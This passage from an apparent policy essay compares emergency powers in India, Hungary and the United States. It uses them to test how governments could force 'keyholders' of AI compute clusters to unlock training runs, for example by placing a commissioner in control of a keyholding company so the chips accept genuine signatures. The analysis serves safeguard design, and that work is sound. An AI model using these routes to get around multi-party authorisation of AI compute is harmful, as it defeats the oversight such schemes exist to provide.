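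Gandhi's opponents appointed the commission after defeating her, so it was not neutral in every respect. A. G. Noorani thought the Emergency fraudulent, but he argued in Frontline's *Dark days* (2011) that Shah treated her unfairly by letting witnesses accuse her in public for days before calling her to speak. After she returned to office, her government withdrew the reports from sale (NZPA-Reuter, *Anti-Gandhi report withdrawn by Govt*, 1980). These are reasons to be cautious about the commission's view of her motives. They matter less for the detention figures, which came from administrative records and nearly match the count the home minister made before the commission existed.

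### Parliament's approval and the three amendments

Both houses approved the proclamation in late July 1975, within the two months that article 352 allowed. Congress had won about two thirds of the seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, in 1971, so Gandhi, unlike Hitler's government in 1933, didn't need to jail anyone to win the vote. But several people who would have led the opposition in the debate were in prison. The newspapers had been censored for almost a month by then, but a speaker in the Lok Sabha (1975) still complained on 22 July that they gave Narayan full publicity and twisted what the government said.

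Parliament then changed the constitution three times in ways that protected the Emergency or Gandhi herself.

Parliament passed the 38th Amendment in the same week as it approved the proclamation. The amendment made the president's finding that an emergency existed "final and conclusive", so no court could question it on any ground. It also declared that the president could issue a new proclamation while an old one was in force. This settled a doubt about whether the June proclamation was legal, since the one from 1971 was still in force.

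The 39th Amendment followed in August, the day before the Supreme Court was due to hear Gandhi's appeal. It took disputes over the prime minister's election away from the courts and put MISA on a list of statutes that nobody could challenge for violating fundamental rights. In November the Supreme Court struck down the provision that declared her election valid, but upheld the election under electoral laws that parliament had changed retroactively.

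The most sweeping amendment, the 42nd, of 1976, barred the courts from reviewing constitutional amendments and lengthened the terms of the Lok Sabha and the state assemblies from five years to six. A smaller clause stopped any court from demanding to see the government's rules of business. Jit took this for an attempt to hide what had happened on the night of 25 June, since Gandhi had used those rules to bypass her cabinet. Parliament had also used an emergency provision to extend its own term, so the general election due by early 1976 took place in March 1977.

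### The government's justification

According to a government press note, Narayan and others had been inciting the police and the armed forces to disobey orders. The claim had some basis, since Narayan had urged them not to obey orders they thought illegal. Mass protests had also brought down the state government of Gujarat the year before, and many governments would have been alarmed in these circumstances.

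The danger of mutiny explains little of what Gandhi did. An emergency was already in force, and she had a detention law to use. If she feared a mutiny, she would also have wanted advice from the officials responsible for internal security, yet neither the home secretary nor the cabinet secretary knew of the proclamation before the president signed it. The timing fits the court rulings better than the protests, which had gone on for more than a year. The proclamation came thirteen days after the Allahabad judgment and one day after the Supreme Court refused her a full stay. Parliament also removed her election from the courts' jurisdiction, which a threat of mutiny did not require. According to South First's *Fifty years of Emergency*, the Shah Commission concluded that the decision was hers alone and that nothing justified it.

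The government also used its freedom from scrutiny for purposes unrelated to security. It carried out more than 10.7 million sterilisations in two years, many of them under coercion. Several states denied rations, housing or medical care to people who had more than two or three children and refused to be sterilised.

Indira Gandhi's attempt to keep power by escaping the courts was a power grab, even though she called an election in January 1977, lost it and left office. Her defenders can fairly reply that a ruler who meant to govern without elections for good would hardly have called one, though her reasons remain disputed. She also altered the constitution, which went well beyond the powers of Schmitt's commissarial dictator, who may only suspend it.

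### ADM Jabalpur: the Supreme Court steps aside

MISA detainees across India filed habeas corpus petitions in 1975, asking courts to make the state justify holding them. Many argued that officials had broken MISA itself, for example because the wrong official had signed the detention order or had acted out of malice. The government answered that the president's order of 27 June barred any court from hearing the petitions. The high courts of Andhra Pradesh, Kerala and Madras agreed, but six others, including those of Delhi and Bombay, disagreed.

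On 28 April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled for the government by four votes to one. Chief Justice A. N. Ray reasoned as follows:

1. Article 21 is the only source of the right to life and personal liberty against the state. Whatever older rights existed had merged into it.
2. A habeas corpus petition is an attempt to enforce article 21, whatever grounds the petitioner gives.
3. The president had suspended the right to enforce article 21.
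4. No detainee could therefore bring a petition, even if the detention violated MISA or an official had ordered it in bad faith.

Ray maintained that the courts had lost none of their powers, since the order only took away the detainee's standing to approach them. He accepted that the executive could not detain anyone except under a valid law. But after the ruling, a prisoner could not bring a breach of that law before a judge. The court also upheld section 16A(9), which forbade officials to disclose the grounds of a detention, even to judges.

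The wording of the president's order mattered. A 1962 order, issued during the war with China, had applied only under stated conditions, and the court later let detainees argue that their cases fell outside it. The 1975 order had no such conditions, a change that a keyholder's lawyer would have missed by relying on the earlier cases.

At the hearing, Justice Hans Raj Khanna asked the attorney general whether there would be any remedy if a police officer killed someone out of personal enmity. The attorney general replied that there would be none while the Emergency lasted.

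Khanna dissented. He held that the state's need for legal authority to take a person's life or liberty was older than the constitution and would exist even without article 21, so suspending the article could not abolish it. MISA and its limits on officials were still in force, he reasoned, and a court could check whether officials had kept to them. The following January the government passed over Khanna, the senior judge, and appointed M. H. Beg, who had voted with the majority, as chief justice.

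The Supreme Court overruled its 1976 habeas corpus decision 41 years later, in *Puttaswamy* (2017), a case about the right to privacy. Mehrotra's *Habeas Corpus Case and Its Culmination* (2018) treats the two judgments as the beginning and end of one story. The Pioneer's *The judgement that transformed India* notes that one of the judges who overruled the decision, D. Y. Chandrachud, was the son of a judge in the 1976 majority.

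Suppose an unlock order had reached a keyholder in May 1976. It would have rested on a proclamation that the president had signed and that the cabinet and both houses of parliament had approved. The highest court had just refused to let the proclamation's victims sue. Such an order could still have served a power grab, because the people who gave these approvals had little freedom to refuse. A keyholder who had waited for the courts to rule would have waited ten months and then had to comply. Simple facts revealed the purpose, and people could learn them despite the censors. A court had disqualified the prime minister, and her chief opponents had been in prison since the night of the proclamation.

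### The 44th Amendment

The coalition that beat Gandhi passed the 44th Amendment in 1978. Parliament of India's *The Constitution (Forty-fourth Amendment)* (1978) explains that recent experience had shown that "a transient majority" could take away fundamental rights. Nearly every change to the emergency articles responds to something her government had done.

| What happened | What the amendment changed |
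|---|---|
| The government relied on "internal disturbance" | Only war, external aggression or armed rebellion now justify a proclamation |
| The president signed before the cabinet met | He needs the cabinet's decision in writing |
| Parliament had two months to vote, and a simple majority was enough | Each house must approve within one month, by two thirds of those voting and a majority of all its members |
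| The emergency of 1971 was still in force in 1975 | A proclamation lapses after six months unless both houses renew it by the same majorities |
| Parliament had no power of its own to end an emergency | The Lok Sabha can end one by a simple majority, and a tenth of its members can force a sitting on the question |
| The 38th Amendment shut out the courts | The clause that made the president's finding final is gone |
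| Detainees could not challenge an unlawful detention | No order under article 359 can touch articles 20 and 21 |
| An internal emergency suspended free speech | Article 19 gives way only in war or external aggression |
| Censors cut reports of parliamentary debates | The constitution protects substantially true reports of them |
| Parliament extended its term and took the prime minister's election away from the courts | The term is five years again, and the special rule for her election is gone |

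These safeguards are not equally strong. Requiring a written cabinet decision would have forced Gandhi to tell her ministers before the arrests, which might have led to a leak or a resignation. But the same ministers approved everything at six in the morning and would perhaps have done so at ten the night before. "Armed rebellion" is a narrower ground than "internal disturbance", but the *Constitution (44th Amendment) Act, 1978* lets the president act on an imminent danger of rebellion, before anyone has taken up arms. Gandhi could have claimed such a danger by accusing Narayan of inciting soldiers.

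The voting rule is better designed than the one that failed in Germany in 1933. Arresting opponents still makes it easier to reach two thirds of those voting, but the rule also requires a majority of all members, so in a house of 540 at least 271 must vote in favour however many are in prison. Gandhi's party could have met both conditions in 1975, so the rule guards mainly against governments weaker than hers.

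The protection for article 21 is probably the most valuable change, because it depends on neither the cabinet nor parliament. It would have defeated the government's argument in ADM Jabalpur. If a company refused an unlock order and its directors were detained, they could ask a court to release them. But the same amendment removed property from the list of fundamental rights, so a statute could authorise the seizure of the company's servers.

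Parliament let the government choose when each section of the amendment would take effect, and no government has activated section 3, which would have strengthened protections against detention without trial in ordinary times. Every other substantive section was in force by September 1979.

No Indian government has proclaimed a national emergency since 1977, but the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* finds that democracy in India has eroded since 2014, under a government that has used emergency powers over individual states, frequent presidential orders and harsh counterterrorism laws. None of these requires the two-thirds vote now needed for a proclamation under article 352.

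## Enabling acts and repeated renewal: Hungary from 2020

India's 44th Amendment relied on a two-thirds vote to stop a government from prolonging an emergency on its own. In Hungary, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally, the KDNP, already held two thirds of the seats in parliament when the coronavirus arrived in March 2020. Orbán governed under emergency powers for most of the next six years, while parliament met and national elections took place on schedule. In April 2020 his government replaced the managers of a private company by decree within a day, which is probably the closest precedent for replacing a compute keyholder.

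### The state of danger

In 2020 Hungary's constitution, the Fundamental Law, provided for six "special legal orders" (English text in Venice Commission, 2021). The gravest, such as the state of emergency for armed attempts to seize power, had to be declared by two thirds of all members of parliament. The government could declare a state of danger, which was meant for natural and industrial disasters, without a parliamentary vote.

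During a state of danger, the government could suspend statutes or depart from them by decree. It could also suspend most fundamental rights, but not the right to life, the ban on torture or the main protections for criminal defendants. It could not suspend the Fundamental Law itself or restrict the work of the Constitutional Court.

The main limit on a decree was that it lapsed after fifteen days unless parliament authorised the government to extend it. A government that wanted to keep a cluster unlocked by decree for three months would therefore have had to ask parliament within about the first two weeks. The state of danger itself had no time limit. The Fundamental Law required whoever had declared a special legal order to end it once the conditions for it had passed, so the government, having declared the state of danger, also decided when it was over.

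### What Act XII changed

The government declared a state of danger on 11 March 2020, and on 30 March the Hungarian National Assembly passed an enabling act, *Act XII of 2020 on the containment of coronavirus*. Section 2 let the government suspend statutes by decree to protect health, property, rights and "the stability of the national economy". The decrees had to be necessary for and proportionate to fighting the epidemic and its harmful effects, but the mention of the economy gave the government wide discretion.

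Section 3 removed the fifteen-day limit by authorising the government, in advance, to extend all its decrees until the state of danger ended. It also confirmed the decrees already issued. Because the government decided when the state of danger ended, the decrees would last as long as it wanted. The Act had no sunset, a date on which a power lapses unless renewed.

Under section 3, Parliament could withdraw the authorisation at any time. Section 9 did not list section 3 among the provisions that needed a two-thirds majority, so a simple majority was apparently enough. But the governing bloc held two thirds of the seats, and would have kept a simple majority unless about a quarter of its own members changed sides. The Act also banned by-elections and referendums until the emergency was over, so voters could not shrink the majority or formally object to what it did.

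Section 10 added two offences to the Criminal Code. The first was obstructing quarantine and similar measures. The second was telling a large audience something false, or distorting something true, during a special legal order in a way that could make the authorities' protective measures less effective. The second carried one to five years in prison, and prosecutors did not have to show that the statement had done any harm.

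Parliament tied the offence to special legal orders in general rather than to the epidemic, so it would also apply in the next emergency. A keyholder who told reporters that an unlock order served the ruling party rather than public safety could have been prosecuted if the authorities called the claim a distortion. Fear of prosecution could stop keyholders from saying publicly that they were under pressure.

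### From one emergency to the next

On 16 June 2020 parliament voted unanimously to lift the special legal order, as D&T's *State of Danger Replaced by Disease Control Preparedness* (2020) reported. Legally, parliament could only ask the government to do this. According to the University of Dunaújváros' *The state of emergency is over* (2020), the bill called on the government to end the emergency, and Act XII would cease to apply when the government did so. The text in Magyar Közlöny (2020), the official gazette, left the prime minister to announce the date.

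The government ended the state of danger the next day. But alongside the first act, parliament had passed a second that created a "health crisis" regime, and the government declared a health crisis that night. This let the government rule by decree again, and the government itself would review the need for the regime every three months. The new regime was based on health legislation, not on the special legal orders in the Fundamental Law. If keyholder rules had treated only constitutional emergencies as suspect, they would have stopped applying in June, although rule by decree continued.

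As infections rose in November 2020, the government declared another state of danger and parliament passed a second enabling act, this time limited to ninety days. Parliament passed a third in February 2021 and extended it until 2022.

In May 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, parliament adopted the Tenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law, which let the government declare a state of danger because of an armed conflict, war or humanitarian disaster in a neighbouring country. Orbán declared one the same month. The new ground did not require fighting in Hungary, and the Hungarian government could not end the war, so the justification would be available for as long as Russia and Ukraine fought.

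Parliament then repeatedly renewed the state of danger. In October 2025 it extended the state of danger to May 2026, past the general election due that April (Telex, *Hungarian parliament extends state of danger until next May*, 2025).

The rules on renewal changed several times over these years, and on paper they became stricter:

| Regime | Limit on its duration | Who had to agree to continue |
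|---|---|---|
| State of danger, March to June 2020 | None | The government |
| Health crisis, from June 2020 | Review every three months | The government |
| States of danger for the pandemic, November 2020 to 2022 | Fixed periods | A majority in parliament |
| State of danger for the war, under the later rules | Fixed periods | Two thirds of parliament |
| Power to override statutes by decree, from January 2026 | Fixed periods | Two thirds of parliament |

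Fidesz and the KDNP could supply every vote in the right-hand column without help from the opposition.

The last row comes from the Fifteenth Amendment, passed in 2025. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary to tighten emergency powers as constitutional changes take effect* presents it as narrowing the government's power, because decrees could override statutes only with parliament's explicit permission. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights organisation, points out that the amendment also removed the time limit on the state of danger, so the government could now maintain it without parliament's approval. Both descriptions are accurate, and the same party controlled both the vote that parliament gained and the one it gave up.

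### Military teams in strategic companies

In March 2020 Orbán's government set up a military task force to oversee companies it considered strategic. Within about a month it had assigned teams to 104 of them. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2020), some official statements described the companies' cooperation as voluntary, while others suggested that the government had imposed the teams. The government had expressly instructed the task force to prepare for the state to take control of the companies.

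Most of the companies probably noticed little. *Government uses emergency powers to take over management of a public company*, a client note by the Budapest law firm Lakatos Köves, says that those on the list had so far been required to draw up operating plans and name a contact person for the task force. These requirements fall far short of seizure, but a government that already knows how a plant operates and whom to call can take it over much faster.

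On 6 April a further decree let the defence minister designate any company as critical infrastructure on his own initiative and within two days. The company had no right of appeal. Normally an authority for the sector, such as the central bank for financial firms, would have decided after an assessment. DLA Piper, an international law firm, confirmed in its summary of the decree that the minister could begin without a report. The decree lapsed with the state of danger in June, but the designations remained in force.

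In May 2020 parliament wrote much of this into permanent law. During any special legal order, the government may now set the conditions on which it takes control of critical infrastructure. It does not have to show that anything is wrong with the company, and the Helsinki Committee notes that the act does not provide for compensation. Another clause, which applies even when there is no emergency, lets the authorities that supervise critical infrastructure obtain a company's business secrets. Nobody has tested whether a keyholder's cryptographic key would count as a business secret, but a government lawyer could argue that it does.

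### The takeover of Kartonpack

Kartonpack was a packaging manufacturer listed on the Budapest stock exchange, and its ownership had been in dispute for years. According to Lakatos Köves, the authorities had seized the majority stake, more than 60 per cent, in a criminal case but had not enforced the seizure. Another shareholder, with more than 30 per cent, could not vote because of an accusation of insider trading. The company was also in litigation with the agency that manages the Hungarian state's assets.

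On Friday 17 April 2020 the government signed a decree placing Kartonpack under state control. The signature was electronic, at 10.48 in the morning, and the decree took effect at 11.00. It put a government commissioner in charge, with powers that included:

- deciding everything that would normally be up to the shareholders or the board;
- withdrawing anyone's right to represent the company, including its lawyers;
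- cancelling its contracts with immediate effect;
- giving orders to the supervisory board, which exists to check the management.

The commissioner dismissed the entire management that day and appointed a new one. On Monday the company postponed its general meeting indefinitely. On Tuesday and Wednesday five long-running lawsuits ended, and the Helsinki Committee thinks this was most probably because Kartonpack withdrew its claims or conceded the other side's. On 30 April the commissioner dismissed the auditor. Because the company had no audited annual report, the central bank, the Magyar Nemzeti Bank (2020), warned it about its disclosure duties and suspended trading in its shares.

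Sources disagree on whether Kartonpack was on the list of companies with a military team. Lakatos Köves states that it never was, but the Helsinki Committee, writing two months later, reports that the government added it on the day of the takeover. This makes little legal difference, since the commissioner's powers came from a decree about Kartonpack alone.

Even before the pandemic, a 2011 statute on disasters let the Hungarian government appoint a commissioner to exercise shareholders' powers, but only as far as necessary to avert an emergency or lessen its effects. Lakatos Köves doubted that replacing the management could meet that test, and concluded that the government had relied on Act XII to depart from the statute. The firm also thought a challenge by shareholders was unlikely to succeed. The 2011 statute provided for compensation, but the authority that ordered a takeover would also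 decide the claims, and Hungarian courts tended to refuse damages for harm caused by legislation.

The commissioner's best-documented acts were ending lawsuits, postponing a shareholders' meeting and dismissing an auditor. These had little to do with supplying packaging for food and medicine, which can be important in an epidemic, but they make sense as ways to settle a fight over ownership. Lakatos Köves mentioned this as one possible reading, and added that the government had also avoided the public offer that securities law requires from anyone taking control of a listed company.

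The June legislation let the state keep control of Kartonpack after the state of danger ended, until 15 August 2020 at the latest. By then the commissioner had made decisions that were hard to reverse. If he had instead approved an AI training run, the finished model would still have existed after his powers lapsed.

A government could use the Hungarian method to get around the technical protection for private keyholders. The chips in Aarne and Petrie's proposal would reject the signature of a keyholder newly appointed by law, but under this method the company keeps its key and its place in the scheme, and a commissioner decides when it signs. The chips would accept the signature because it is genuine. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the government would have to take over three keyholders within its jurisdiction, but it could issue all three decrees at once.

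Twelve minutes is also too short for the old managers to convene a board or reach a judge. Even if their lawyer got to court, the commissioner could withdraw the lawyer's authority and drop the case.

### The government's defence and its critics

Orbán's government argued, correctly, that parliament could take back the powers at any time and that other states were also ruling by decree. Many European governments used emergency powers in spring 2020. The minister Gergely Gulyás predicted that year that the special legal order would end sooner in Hungary than in most of Europe, while the left accused the government of wanting to keep it for ever. The first state of danger ended after fourteen weeks, although critics of Act XII had warned that it could last indefinitely.

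Kim Lane Scheppele, a legal scholar at Princeton, argued in 2020 that the Act put no effective limit on what Orbán could decree or for how long. She did not consider the June repeal a real retreat, because the accompanying laws made it easy to restore the same powers. Later events largely supported her view. Mészáros (2024) wrote in *How Misuse of Emergency Powers Dismantled the Rule of Law in Hungary* that the government used emergencies to expand its political power and issued decrees even when the country was in no immediate danger.

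The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the constitutional amendments adopted by the Hungarian parliament* (2021) covered the Ninth Amendment, which parliament passed in December 2020 to redesign the special legal orders. The commission welcomed the reduction from six types of special legal order to three. It also found that requiring two thirds of parliament to extend a state of danger was consistent with its advice that the opposition should take part in such decisions.

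The Venice Commission objected mainly to the abolition of the National Defence Council, which would have governed during a national crisis. The council included the leaders of all the parliamentary groups, including the opposition. The amendment gave its powers to the government, and the explanatory memorandum justified this by the need for fast decisions. The Commission did not find the change incompatible with the rule of law as such, but wrote that concentrating emergency powers in this way "cannot be considered an encouraging sign". It also noted that the amendment left most of the details to later legislation, so the extent of the powers was still unknown.

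The Defence Council mattered because a reserved seat on it let an opposition leader at least see the papers and object, whatever the result of the last election. Hungary abolished the council and adopted a two-thirds rule, which gives the opposition a say only when the governing party needs opposition votes.

The government issued more than a thousand emergency decrees between 2020 and 2024. Many dealt with real problems, though not always the emergency it cited. Some capped fuel prices or shops' profit margins. Others suspended loan payments for farmers hit by frost and drought, or for pig breeders whose animals had foot-and-mouth disease. A legislature could have passed such measures, and they didn't threaten anyone's ability to vote or sue.

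Other measures were harder to justify. The government invoked the war in Ukraine to give the justice minister access to investigative and secret service files on a human trafficking case in Hungary, and permission to disclose details from them. On 3 February 2026, less than ten weeks before the general election, it ordered the dismissal of lawsuits against the state over a tax, brought by at least four municipalities, including Budapest. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Blocking Lawsuits Undermines Rule of Law* (2026), all of these municipalities were led by opposition parties or independents, and the decree required them to pay the tax in full.

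That decree came about a month after the stricter rules of the Fifteenth Amendment took effect. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) called the new requirement for parliamentary authorisation largely illusory while the government had a stable two-thirds majority. For a keyholder, the case is as worrying as Kartonpack. If a company sued to block an unlock order, the government could cancel the lawsuit by decree without interfering with the company's management.

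These decrees were less severe than Indira Gandhi's emergency. Orbán did not jail opposition leaders or postpone a general election, and he left office when he lost one. But the municipal decree was an open attempt to escape the courts, which is one mark of a power grab. Kartonpack is a less certain case because the full reasons for the takeover are not public.

With two thirds of parliament, the government could already pass almost any statute and amend the constitution. Emergency powers mainly gave it speed and surprise. Parliament has to publish a bill and debate it, which would have given Kartonpack's managers days rather than minutes to react. In a country where one party dominates the legislature, keyholders who distrust emergency orders would therefore gain some warning, but the government could still make the same demand by statute.

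### How the state of danger ended

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz, ending Orbán's sixteen years in power. The state of danger was due to expire in mid-May. Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) reports that Magyar asked the outgoing government to extend it to 31 May, because about 160 emergency decrees were still in force and would all lapse at once, but Orbán's government refused.

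The new parliament therefore voted at its first sitting, on 9 May, to turn emergency decrees into statute. According to DLA Piper's *Hungary* (2026), the state of danger ended on 13 May and the new statute, Act XIV of 2026, took effect the next day. The measures that survived included the subsidised fuel price and a revised cap on profit margins. Magyar said that Hungary was "returning to normality" (Erkul Dayanc, *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war*, 2026).

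The expiry date meant little until May 2026, when it had some effect because the people who would have had to renew the powers no longer stood to gain from them. A sunset clause requires another vote, which restrains a government only if the government might lose it. In a parliamentary system, the prime minister who uses the powers usually leads the majority that renews them, and a two-thirds requirement does not change this when that majority holds two thirds of the seats. An unlock order that expires in ninety days would give keyholders little reassurance if the same party could extend it every ninety days. They would learn more by asking whether renewal needs the consent of anyone outside the governing party.

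Orbán's emergency decrees would have lapsed automatically at the sunset in May 2026, but so many people had come to rely on them that his opponents rushed to preserve the ones they needed. The same could happen with compute. If hospitals or tax offices had run on an unlocked cluster for four years, a later government might hesitate to let the original order lapse, even if it disliked the order.

Magyar's government kept an emergency regime it inherited, the "state of crisis caused by mass migration", which has been in place since 2016. Orbán's governments created it through ordinary legislation, so the end of the state of danger did not affect it. In September 2026 the new government extended it to the end of the year. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026), the conditions that could justify it did not exist.

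## Declared national emergencies in the United States

An American president can renew a national emergency by publishing a notice, without the parliamentary vote that Hungary required to renew most of its emergencies. About fifty American emergencies are in force. The oldest dates from November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. These emergencies give a president less power than Hindenburg or Gandhi had, because they don't suspend any part of the constitution. A declaration only activates powers that Congress has written into particular statutes, and whether any of those powers covers a compute cluster depends on the statute's wording.

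### The National Emergencies Act step by step

Before 1976 an emergency had no automatic end date. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four old ones still in effect, as Becky Little recounts for the History channel's website. One was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, one was Harry Truman's from the Korean War, and two were Richard Nixon's. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and laid down a procedure. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) outlines the steps:

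1. The president declares an emergency by sending a proclamation to Congress and publishing it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The Act doesn't define an emergency, and nobody else has to agree that there is one.
2. He names the statutes under which he or his officials will act, either in the declaration or in a later order.
3. The emergency lapses after a year unless he publishes a notice that it continues. He can do this every year without limit.
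4. Congress can vote to end the emergency at any time.

The second step gives a keyholder something to check, because an American president who declares an emergency without naming a statute gains nothing.

The rule that emergencies lapse unless renewed each year has been a weak limit. One emergency, over Iranian oil, was renewed in January 2017 and not again until March 2018, so it technically lapsed for two months in 2018, according to *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list kept by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. Presidents have kept renewing it since.

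### Why Congress can rarely end an emergency

As Congress first wrote the Act, a simple majority in each house could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president. Congress lost this power because of an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The immigration authorities had decided not to deport a student who had overstayed his visa, and the House of Representatives, acting alone under a statute that allowed it to, voted to reverse that decision. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president.

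The Act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president, so this method failed the same test. In 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each house. If everyone votes, that means 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, so a president can keep an emergency in force with the support of only 34 senators.

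In February 2019, Donald Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had repeatedly refused him the money. Goitein (2025) points out in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that unlawful crossings were then near a forty-year low, and that Trump himself said "I didn't need to do this." Both houses voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The Brennan Center noted that the emergency remained in place.

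Congress can still end an emergency when the president doesn't resist. In April 2023 it ended the national emergency over the coronavirus with Joe Biden's signature, about a month before he had planned to end it. India's Lok Sabha can now end an emergency by a simple majority even if the government objects, a power close to the one Congress had under the original Act.

### Fifty emergencies and 137 powers

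Reason's *The Government Shutdown Isn't Stopping Trump From Amassing 'Emergency' Powers* (2025) reports roughly 50 emergencies in force in mid-2025. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives the number as 48. The Brennan Center lists 91 declarations between November 1979 and June 2026, including those that have ended.

Most declared national emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments and groups, in places such as Sudan, Burma and Ethiopia, and few Americans would notice if they ended. The pace of declarations has risen lately. The list has eleven by Trump between January 2025 and January 2026. Biden made eleven in four years and Barack Obama twelve in eight, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*.

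The Brennan Center has identified 137 statutory powers that may become available when the president declares an emergency, and 13 more that need a declaration by Congress. They range from waiving rules on dumping rubbish at sea to building military installations without the usual approval.

A president can also attach new measures to an old emergency. Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025 and later issued orders under it on mineral production, the electricity grid and coal power. The grid order cited demand from AI data centres. A president might therefore try to reach compute through an emergency that had been in force for years, and a keyholder who watched only for new declarations could miss the start of the attempt.

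### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Most declared emergencies activate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA. The Supreme Court summarised the Act's conditions in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) before ruling on Trump's tariffs. The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and declare a national emergency over it. He may then, among other things, block, regulate, "direct and compel" or prohibit the use or transfer of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest.

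Suppose a foreign state's investment fund owns a tenth of a large American cluster. The president declares that foreign hackers threaten the power grid, invokes IEEPA, and orders the keyholders to approve a job. His lawyers would cite the statute's words "direct and compel" and "use". The company would reply that a minority foreign stake doesn't let him command the whole cluster. The Court described IEEPA's verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", which favours the company, but it was not considering an order of this kind. If the owners, customers and keyholders are all American and no foreigner has an interest in the property, IEEPA gives the president no authority over the cluster.

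The same language could support an order to give the state's work priority or to drop limits on its use, and would face the same objection. An order to surrender the facility is harder to justify, because blocking freezes property without transferring ownership. A 2001 amendment allows confiscation, but only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from foreigners who took part.

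The government could also use IEEPA to exclude a keyholder. In February 2025 Trump declared an emergency to impose sanctions on the International Criminal Court, and the government could similarly forbid American companies to deal with an international agency that held a key. But this wouldn't unlock anything, because a keyholder who cannot sign is counted as refusing. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the government would still need three signatures from the remaining four keyholders, and IEEPA doesn't let it appoint a replacement.

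Refusing an IEEPA order is risky even if its legality is doubtful, because a person who wilfully violates one faces up to twenty years in prison. Keyholders who refused would need to be very confident in their lawyers' reading of "any interest".

### Executive Order 13984 and foreign cloud customers

On 19 January 2021, Trump applied IEEPA to rented computing power through Executive Order 13984, which rests on an emergency that Obama declared in 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad. The order directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. It also allowed the department to prohibit or restrict accounts held by particular foreigners, or by customers in particular countries, if hackers were using American cloud services through those people or countries.

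In January 2024 the department proposed detailed rules. They would also have made companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The order does not directly support any of the five demands. It lets the government find out who is renting compute and cut some of them off, which might free capacity that officials could then rent. Its rules concern foreign customers, and it does not oblige a company to run the government's jobs. It matters as a precedent because a president regulated access to compute under an emergency nearly six years old, without having to declare a new one.

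### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Congress wrote section 706 of the Communications Act in 1934 with radio and telegraph stations in mind, and presidents last used it in the Second World War. A government lawyer might try to apply three of its powers, each with a different trigger, to a cluster.

During a war, the president can order any "carrier" covered by the Act to prioritise communications that he considers essential to national defence. Telephone companies are carriers, but companies that rent out AI chips generally aren't, so this power would be more useful for moving data to a cluster than for running anything on it.

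When the President proclaims a national emergency of any kind, he can close radio stations or let a government department use or control them. The same power covers other devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, but only those "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". This excludes servers, even though their chips emit such radiation when running.

The most dangerous of the powers concerns "wire communication". If the president proclaims a war or a threat of war, he can close any facility for wire communication, remove its equipment, or let a government department use or control the facility, with compensation to the owner. The Act defines wire communication to include facilities and services "incidental" to sending signals by cable. A data centre that carries messages or serves websites might fit that definition. One that only trains models fits it poorly, though a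 president could try the argument, and a court would have to decide how much of modern computing counts as incidental to sending signals by cable.

| Demand | IEEPA | Executive Order 13984 | Section 706 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a job or hand over keys | Arguable if a foreigner has an interest in the property | No | Arguable in war or threat of war |
| Give the state priority | Arguable on the same condition | Only by removing foreign customers | Carriers only, in war |
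| Drop limits on use | Arguable on the same condition | No | Arguable in war or threat of war |
| Replace the keyholders | Can exclude a foreign one, cannot appoint another | No | Not expressly |
| Surrender the facility | Only a foreign attacker's property | No | Arguable in war or threat of war |

"Arguable" means that a lawyer could defend the order without embarrassment. It doesn't mean that a court would uphold it.

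### The steel seizure of 1952

A president might also claim that the Constitution itself lets him act without a statute. Truman did this on 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, when he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. A strike at the mills was due to begin within hours, and Truman feared it would cut off the supply of weapons. Sawyer told the steel companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. The companies complied under protest and sued.

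The emergency Truman had declared in 1950 was still in force, but he named no statute that allowed the seizure. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorized the seizure.

Later courts have relied more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done:

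1. If Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own authority and whatever Congress can give him.
2. If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, he has only his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. If the act goes against the express or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". A court can uphold him only by finding that Congress had no say in the matter.

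Jackson held that Truman had acted against the will of Congress, which had provided other ways to deal with strikes and property and had chosen not to authorise seizures like this one.

Congress has passed no law on compute keyholders, so an unlock order without a statutory basis would probably fall into the zone of twilight. Advocates of k-of-n authorisation could change that by persuading Congress to establish the keyholders in law and specify when the government may overrule them. A president who bypassed those rules would be acting against the will of Congress, and courts would have much stronger grounds to stop him.

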